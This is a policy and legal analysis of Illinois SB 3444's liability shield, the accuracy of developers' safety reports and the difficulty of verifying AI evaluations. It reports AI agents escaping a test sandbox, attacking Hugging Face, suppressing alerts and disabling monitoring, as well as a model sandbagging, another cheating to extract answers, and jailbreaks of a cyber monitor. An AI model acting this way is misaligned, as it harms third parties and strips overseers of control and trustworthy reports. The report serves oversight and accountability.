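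If the law banned companies from weakening their safety frameworks, they would have to keep outdated tests and useless precautions, and they would make very few promises because they could never withdraw them. A legislature could instead require each model to stay under the protocol in force when its training began. This would stop a company from changing the rules for a model after seeing its results, while still letting it change its policy for the next one.

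Under ordinary negligence law, the families could show the jury both versions of the protocol and ask why the company dropped a precaution it had once thought worth taking. With the shield in place, that evidence would matter mainly if it helped prove recklessness.

### Who would have had to prove what

Most disputes over SB 3444's shield would have been about adherence, and the bill did not specify which side had to prove it. Other legislation does assign the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act puts it on anyone who sues a verification organization. AGORA's text of SB 53 divides it in retaliation suits. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

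Under ordinary Illinois practice, the developer would probably have had to prove that it had followed its report, as with an affirmative defense. In *Van Meter v. Darien Park District* (2003), the Illinois Supreme Court held that public bodies claiming statutory immunity must raise and prove it, and SB 3444's legal protection works in much the same way. Putting the burden on the developer also makes practical sense because it has the records.

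It is less clear which side would have had to prove the condition about intent and recklessness. Because it appears in the same sentence as the other conditions, a court reading the text strictly might have required the developer to prove that it was not reckless. But Illinois plaintiffs normally have to plead and prove any fault worse than negligence, so a court could reasonably have split the burden, with the developer proving that it published and followed its protocol and the families proving recklessness.

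The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. SB 3444 had no retention rule, and a company can usually delete old test logs routinely until it has reason to expect a lawsuit. If nobody can establish which version the staff tested, the developer loses its legal protection if it has the burden of proof, but keeps it if the families do.

### The lawsuit, stage by stage

Suppose the families of the 150 dead sue for negligence in a Chicago court. The developer's lawyers would first ask the judge to dismiss the case under an Illinois procedure for defenses that do not appear in the complaint. They would attach the protocol, the transparency report and a sworn statement from the head of safety that the company had followed its protocol.

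The families would have little to answer with, since they don't yet have the company's files. Under Illinois court rules, they could file their own statement that the important facts are known only to the company's staff, and the judge could let them question witnesses before ruling, or refuse. SB 3444 did not guarantee discovery, but it also did not pause it, which the FRONTIER Act would do in suits against assessors.

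If the families got that far, they could use discovery to obtain nearly anything relevant to whether the company kept its promises, including test logs, the date training ended, drafts and unredacted versions of the transparency report, and emails about the release. They could also question the engineers under oath and demand records from outside testers. The judge could order everyone to keep trade secrets and details of dangerous chemistry confidential.

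Illinois also gives companies' communications with their lawyers less protection than federal courts do when they apply federal law. Its attorney-client privilege covers mainly the top decision-makers and the advisers they rely on, so an engineer's memo warning the legal department that the tests were out of date might not be privileged.

The families could use two dates to defeat the shield. The engineer testifies that the tests ended on May 3, but the training log runs until May 24. If the company disputed what its promise meant, for example by claiming that the May 3 version was "finished" in every way that mattered, the judge would have to leave any genuine factual dispute to the jury. Defeating the shield would only allow the families to continue with an ordinary negligence suit.

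If the families lived in Illinois and the company were based elsewhere, the company could probably move the case to federal court. Illinois law would still govern the shield and the burden of proof, while federal rules would govern motions and discovery.

### Sorting the conditions by the proof they need

The table sorts SB 3444's conditions by how a court could have established each one.

| Condition | Proof needed |
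|---|---|
| Published a protocol covering every listed topic | A look at the website or an archived copy |
| Published a transparency report at release | A look at the website or an archived copy |
| Agreed to the European requirements | A public list of signatories, or the agreement |
| Made a qualifying federal agreement | The agreement itself |
| Redacted only what was necessary | Internal records, including the unredacted text |
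| Summarized its test results accurately | Internal records, including results it left out |
| Adhered to the protocol until release | Internal records and testimony from staff |
| Complied with another state's similar framework | Internal records, if that state also requires adherence |
| Did not reasonably foresee a material difference from an evaluated model | Internal records, plus a finding about what the developer expected and whether that was reasonable |
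| Did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | A finding about state of mind |

A judge can decide whether the website conditions were met at the start of a case, often without hearing a witness. Conditions that depend on internal records usually can't be decided until discovery. A jury normally decides state of mind, which it has to infer from what people wrote and did.

The developer's choice of route would therefore have affected how much the families learned. On the main route, the developer had to prove adherence, which would have given the families a strong argument for access to its files. A developer that had signed the European code needed only the signature and a protocol, and could have asked the court to dismiss the case before handing over any test records. To avoid dismissal, the families would have had to allege recklessness. Illinois courts expect a complaint to contain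 specific facts, but the facts that would show recklessness were in the company's files. Unless an employee came forward or an email leaked, the families might have lost before they could ask which version of the model the company had tested.

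## How accurate and complete have published reports proved to be?

Outsiders rarely see the test records behind a safety report. They can count its omissions, compare it with what the company promised, or wait for contradictory evidence from an accident or an employee. The problems they have found so far are mostly omissions and disputes over whether companies kept their promises, partly because missing information is much easier to spot from outside than a false number.

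### Grading the documents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 41, and IBM scored highest with 95, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers had added new criteria and made several old ones harder to satisfy (Stanford University, 2025).

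The companies supplied much of the evidence. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted a report on their main model, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A high score has little to do with how dangerous a model is. IBM's entry was Granite 3.3, a family of small models far below the 10^26 threshold, so SB 3444 would not have covered it. The edition came out in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, so it describes what companies disclosed when no American state required them to.

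The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' conduct as well as their disclosures. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI. The July 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, four of which appear below. The numbers in brackets are grade averages on a scale where an A+ equals 4.3.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
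|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

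The reviewers gave the top three companies their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, meaning preparation for systems that people might lose control of. They also found that Anthropic had retreated from a promise to pause and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

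These grades depend partly on what companies choose to tell the institute. Five companies answered its survey for the previous edition, as Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. In *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), eWeek warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

A third review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assesses only what developers promise in their safety frameworks. It scores the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact mistake.

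None of these reviews compares a company's statements with its test records. The developer in the gas attack would have earned credit for its published framework and its report with test results. Reviewers would not have marked it down for testing the wrong version of the model, because no outsider knew it had done so.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The best-documented dispute over whether a developer followed its own safety framework began on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the SB 53 complaint, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at this rating. Misalignment means a model acting against its developer's intentions. The group said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place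 and had therefore violated both its framework and the law.

The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the risks of a model with High cyber capability, including the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its oversight "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The next column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", but does not mention autonomy.

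OpenAI defended itself in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), writing that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and that the company meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had both.

OpenAI's reading has some merit, because the safeguards address the risk in the neighboring column, and that risk depends partly on autonomy. An earlier outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said High cyber capability was "probably" enough to trigger the safeguards.

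The critics still have the better argument, because OpenAI wrote limits next to the safeguards it wanted to limit, as with "for external deployment", but wrote no such limit about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

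OpenAI's reading also leaves a question of fact that nobody could settle. The company acknowledges in the card that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. The other evidence in the card is mixed:

- The model completed 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy".
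- CAISI, the federal evaluator, found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of work.
- Irregular, an outside security lab, gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them.

A company that makes a promise depend on something it cannot measure leaves a court very little to enforce.

OpenAI did have some protection in place, having monitored how its staff used its coding models for five months. But the system reviewed activity after the fact, and OpenAI concedes in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. If the critics' reading is right, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it does not excuse a failure to comply.

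No ruling on the claim was public by mid-November 2026. California sued OpenAI that month over a different event. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The caption alone does not rule out a role for SB 53, because California's unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes.

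The Midas Project has made similar complaints about other companies, including Google, as Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model, that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied.

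A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but it has shown only that the timing looks suspicious. Outsiders could not check this because they could not tell which model they were using. Google said it had run additional safety evaluations before the launch.

The complaint against xAI is easier to assess because the company had committed to a numerical limit. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. That is a poor excuse unless the framework contained such an exception, and readers could judge it without seeing internal records.

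### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the following months, several developers disclosed that their models had also reached outside systems. The timing shows how much the public depended on the victim or the developer to disclose these incidents.

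| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Days later, after Hugging Face told OpenAI | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | By July 30 | July 30, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents probe federal websites | Summer | By late September, after a review of model behavior | Late September, from OpenAI |

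Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), which attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. The federal websites belonged to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

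Other cases have been reported in less detail. Models from Google and Meta also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to the Swiss news report *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* from cash.ch. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, California alleges that OpenAI's agents reached government databases containing sensitive health information. The state counts at least 80 incidents involving OpenAI, including the one at Hugging Face.

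OpenAI had publicly warned about part of this danger. In its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it explained that a model with strong hacking skills could cause trouble inside the company before anyone outside used it. OpenAI also reported that the model had found and used unintended weaknesses in two of the tests it was given, and acknowledged that the company's monitoring could not prevent harm.

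But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack was driven mainly by a research model that the company used only internally. No transparency report covered that model, because American laws require one only when a developer releases a model. SB 3444 would have had the same gap, so a developer could have met all the bill's document conditions while an unreleased model was attacking other companies.

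California's lawsuit is partly about accuracy. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, while for several weeks it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had admitted the limits of its monitoring in the February card. That admission would help it answer the charge of deception, but it would also help the state show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. No court had tested either side's claims by mid-November.

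The attack also revived the argument about OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts said the models involved seemed to have reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*...). One version of the threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

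In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release, saying it needed the time to strengthen its research environments. The pause was a real sacrifice, but it was narrower than a halt to development, and OpenAI did not present it as an admission that the Hugging Face models had been Critical.

### Did any law require disclosure?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

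The Hugging Face attack might fit that last category. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability rather than escape, and the agents did get around its controls. It is less clear whether they deceived the company or simply went unnoticed. OpenAI told the public about the attack on July 21. If the attack counted, and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the company had until August 4 to tell the state.

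Anthropic's breaches are less likely to qualify if they came from badly configured tests and nobody was hurt. In either case, SB 53 would have required a report to officials, which it exempts from California's public records law. New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, but does not take effect until 2027. So no American AI law required either company to tell the public what had happened.

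Officials have also struggled to get the full story afterwards. In an August 4 letter to OpenAI, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), a group of state attorneys general faulted the company for not confirming that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

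By November the state was alleging, in a passage of its complaint that The Vanguard reproduces, that OpenAI had sent it only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI disputes this and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But if the complaint is accurate, even an official with subpoena power could not quickly check a developer's public account against its files. The families in the gas attack would have less power and less money than the state.

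### Reports against the developer's own interest

Developers have also published much that they could have kept quiet. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI reported that people it hired spent about 3,500 hours attacking a monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a safeguard on every request in a test set, and 132 other cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK's AI Security Institute built its own universal jailbreak in only about ten hours, and it worked on 78 percent of test requests when the testers allowed up to 200 attempts.

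The card also includes unflattering results from Apollo Research, an outside tester. Apollo found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and that in some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. That finding casts doubt on the card's test scores.

OpenAI was equally open about which versions the testers used. The people attacking the monitor worked with two earlier models, and Apollo and Irregular received a "near-final, representative version". This is close to what the developer did in the gas attack, except that OpenAI told its readers, so they can judge how far the results apply to the released model.

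After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) put the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had found. Anthropic's July disclosure gives that objection some support.

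These disclosures are good evidence that large developers do not simply hide bad news. They are weaker evidence of completeness, because a company can be frank about what it has noticed and still miss the most important failure, as OpenAI did for days in July. Candor also had a legal downside, because Bonta cited the October disclosure in his complaint, along with a later OpenAI research report on how hard capable models are to supervise.

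### What employees can correct

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a report is wrong. California seems to be relying on them, since Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward when it announced the subpoena and again when it sued (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who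 reports through it.

The engineers who tested the early version in the gas attack would probably qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection. A salesperson who noticed that the dates didn't match probably would not, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. SB 53 also doesn't protect contractors, who do some of the testing at AI companies.

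Employees have already added important facts to published accounts, though mostly through the press. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it announced that tests under its framework had found no more than medium risk. In July, citing people familiar with the work, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed those tests into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The employees showed that less work had gone into the rating than a reader would have assumed, though not that the rating was wrong.

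A second case is even closer to the invented one. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported concerns that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released, which a former member of its technical staff called bad practice. OpenAI answered that the versions were basically identical. Outsiders could not check this, but they at least knew to ask which version a report described.

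The Hugging Face attack led to a smaller correction. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Reuters reported in a headline, citing unnamed sources, that the company had not noticed its agents' activity for a week. The attorneys general cited the story in their August letter. OpenAI has since said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

SB 53 would not have protected any of these people for talking to a reporter, since it covers only reports to officials and to people inside the company. An engineer who sends the real test dates to the attorney general is protected, but the public may never learn them. If the attorney general does nothing and the engineer then gives the dates to a newspaper, the law does not protect that disclosure, even though it would let readers correct the report.

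## Why are the test results in a report hard to confirm?

A developer can report its tests honestly and still give readers the wrong idea of how dangerous a model is. A score depends on how the testers ran the model, how they graded its answers and whether the questions were sound. Readers can rarely repeat the tests, because the developer keeps the questions secret, has since changed the model, or never released the version it tested. SB 3444 would have protected a developer for publishing a summary of its results, even if readers could conclude little from them.

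### The same model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same OpenAI model on the same day, 62.7 percent under one harness and 99.9 percent under another. A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, records what has happened and passes on the model's answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

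In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

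Both scores are valid. The score from the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, while the second score is a better guide to danger because an attacker can use every feature of the product. But people easily confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent.

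OpenAI had run into the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on two settings the company uses in its own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

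OpenAI investigated because the first score looked too low for such a capable model. A low score on a chemical weapons test is good news, so a company has much less reason to investigate it. If the test harness had the same fault, the company could report in good faith that the model was safe.

### Grading the answers

METR (2026) got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

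| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, but it based that conclusion partly on long-term trends and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

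A developer that published only the 11.3 hours would have followed the usual rule and reported the result accurately, but its readers would not have known that a different rule gave a figure more than 20 times as high. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examines how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could even create an apparent effect or reverse it.

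### Errors in the tests

In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, because it was "increasingly contaminated", meaning models had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, instead. OpenAI then audited that test too and withdrew the recommendation.

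OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the newer test's 731 tasks are broken. A review that combined AI agents with human judgment found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some tasks rejected correct programs for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete programs. These errors could make a model look weaker or stronger than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

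Even tests written by experts can contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, with 135 fixed and 12 removed. Epoch AI has made only 12 problems public, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors themselves.

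Tests about chemical weapons are secret for better reasons, but secrecy also means that fewer people can check them. Suppose a developer uses a test with 400 questions and treats a score of 60 percent as dangerous, but the grading key has wrong answers for 120 of the questions. A model that answers 75 percent of the other 280 correctly and gets no credit for the 120 scores 210 out of 400, or 52.5 percent. The developer reports that the model is below the threshold, although it scored well above 60 percent on the questions with a correct key.

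### The model tested and the model in use

Even a sound test's results apply only to the model tested, under the conditions of the test. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

The model on sale may also differ from the one tested. Companies often compress models by storing their weights with less precision, which makes them cheaper to run but can make them less capable. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the fuller version answered 58.9 percent. The compressed copy also had less room for text, so compression may not explain the whole gap. A developer that tested the compressed copy and sold the fuller one under the same name would have understated what customers could do with the model.

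Sometimes the public can't use the version that was tested. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, apparently a copy without the usual safeguards. A reader with an ordinary account can't repeat tests on that copy. Readers have even less information about models that a company uses only internally. For example, no transparency report covered the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

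### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers ask a model for help with a nerve agent 300 times, and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate, meaning how often it helps, were 1 percent, the chance of 300 refusals would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most about 1 percent, if the runs are independent and representative of real use.

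The general formula comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of clean runs. For small p, the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians have used this "rule of three" in medicine since the 1980s. Kaur (2026) applies it to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research group.

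| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so a model that passed every one could still fail as often as about once in 700 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A failure rate of one in 700 would be good for rude answers but poor for instructions that could kill 150 people.

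A percentage is hard to interpret if the report doesn't give the number of runs. OpenAI built a test, informed by the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in "0% of cases". That is a large improvement even if the number of runs was small. But zero failures in 30 runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to almost 10 percent, compared with only 0.1 percent for zero failures in 3,000 runs.

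What the company counted also matters. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers could not work out how often a user would get a harmful answer.

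Comparing two models' failure rates takes more test runs than setting a bound on one model's rate. Suppose one model fails on 1 percent of requests and another on half a percent. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 520 prompts each, the size of one popular test set, the chance is about 23 percent. SB 3444 makes an exception for a new model that is not materially different from one the developer has already evaluated. A company could run the same small test on both models, see no clear difference and claim the exception, even if the new model fails twice as often.

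### Why real use breaks the rule

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but test writers usually produce many variations on a few basic requests, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and results within each group are only slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), then 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate.

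The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the model will get after release. A model might refuse all 300 direct requests but answer whenever someone presents the request as a scene from a novel. The true failure rate would then depend almost entirely on how many people use this framing. Attackers look for these weak points and share them, so the failure rate can rise suddenly even if the model hasn't changed.

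Kaur found that the prompts in two popular test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of real user requests. That comparison is weak evidence about attackers because the sample came mostly from ordinary users, who seldom ask for help with weapons.

Skilled testers can provide evidence that would otherwise take many more prompts. Suppose a team would break through 90 percent of the time if a model were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it were acceptably safe. One failed attempt by that team would cut the odds that the model is dangerous, rather than acceptably safe, by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that this is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary test set would provide when testing for a one-in-a-thousand failure. But a hundred prompts count as only one attempt if the tester adjusts each in light of the last.

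To know its own success rate, the team also has to practice on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a team found no danger because the model is safe or because the testers weren't skilled enough to find it.

### Tying a result to a model

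Some of these doubts concern which model was tested and whether the developer reported the score correctly. Technical methods can settle those questions without making the model or the test public.

The simplest method is a cryptographic commitment. Before testing starts, the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, or a similar code, which commits the developer to that exact version. An ordinary hash takes little computation, since a computer only has to read the files once.

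A commitment, such as a published hash of the model, doesn't prove that anyone tested the model or that the company's servers are running it. A developer could publish the hash of one model and serve another. To confirm both, an outsider needs evidence from the computer that ran the test and from the one that serves customers.

### Tests in attested hardware

Some chips can create a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The manufacturer also builds a secret key into each chip. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded in the enclave and signs the hash with a key derived from the secret one. Outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This process is called attestation.

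In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer sends the enclave encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it encrypted questions and grading software. Neither sees what the other sent. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the weights, questions and software, and the statement goes into a public log. When customers later use the model, another enclave checks that it has loaded the same weights before answering. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which customers can read the code that serves the model, so they have grounds to trust the hash it computes from the loaded weights.

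In the gas case, this would let the families learn without a court order that the released model was not the version tested. The test result would include the hash of the earlier version, and the servers would report the hash of the finished one.

The computing overhead of using an enclave has fallen quickly. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors because their enclave couldn't use a graphics chip. It produced about two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics chip outside an enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with a graphics chip. The questions, which covered topics such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, came from a secret reserve that no model had ever processed. The team put the overhead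 at less than 5 percent, but this figure comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, not their own measurements. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit on a single chip, but the largest models don't. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that also encrypts the links between chips, so one enclave can cover several chips. Trask and colleagues still list clusters of many machines as future work.

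Attestation also shifts trust to other companies. The signature proves nothing if the manufacturer's keys leak or the manufacturer colludes with the computer's owner. In the Gemini test, the outsiders also had to trust Google, whose services signed and checked the attestation. Some of Google's software for running the model stayed hidden because rewriting it would have taken too much work. The evaluation institute AVERI, which ran the test with Google, knew about this and accepted it. A court should give such a result less weight than one from a test in which the developer controls none of the checking.

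### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. It can prove that a model with a particular commitment (a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights) got a particular score, while keeping the weights secret. It doesn't depend on a chipmaker's honesty. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on a sample of real models.

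Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose a procedure that also stops a developer from preparing its model for the questions:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model and what range of scores is acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test material and send it to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model, calculates the score and produces a proof.
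5. The auditor checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

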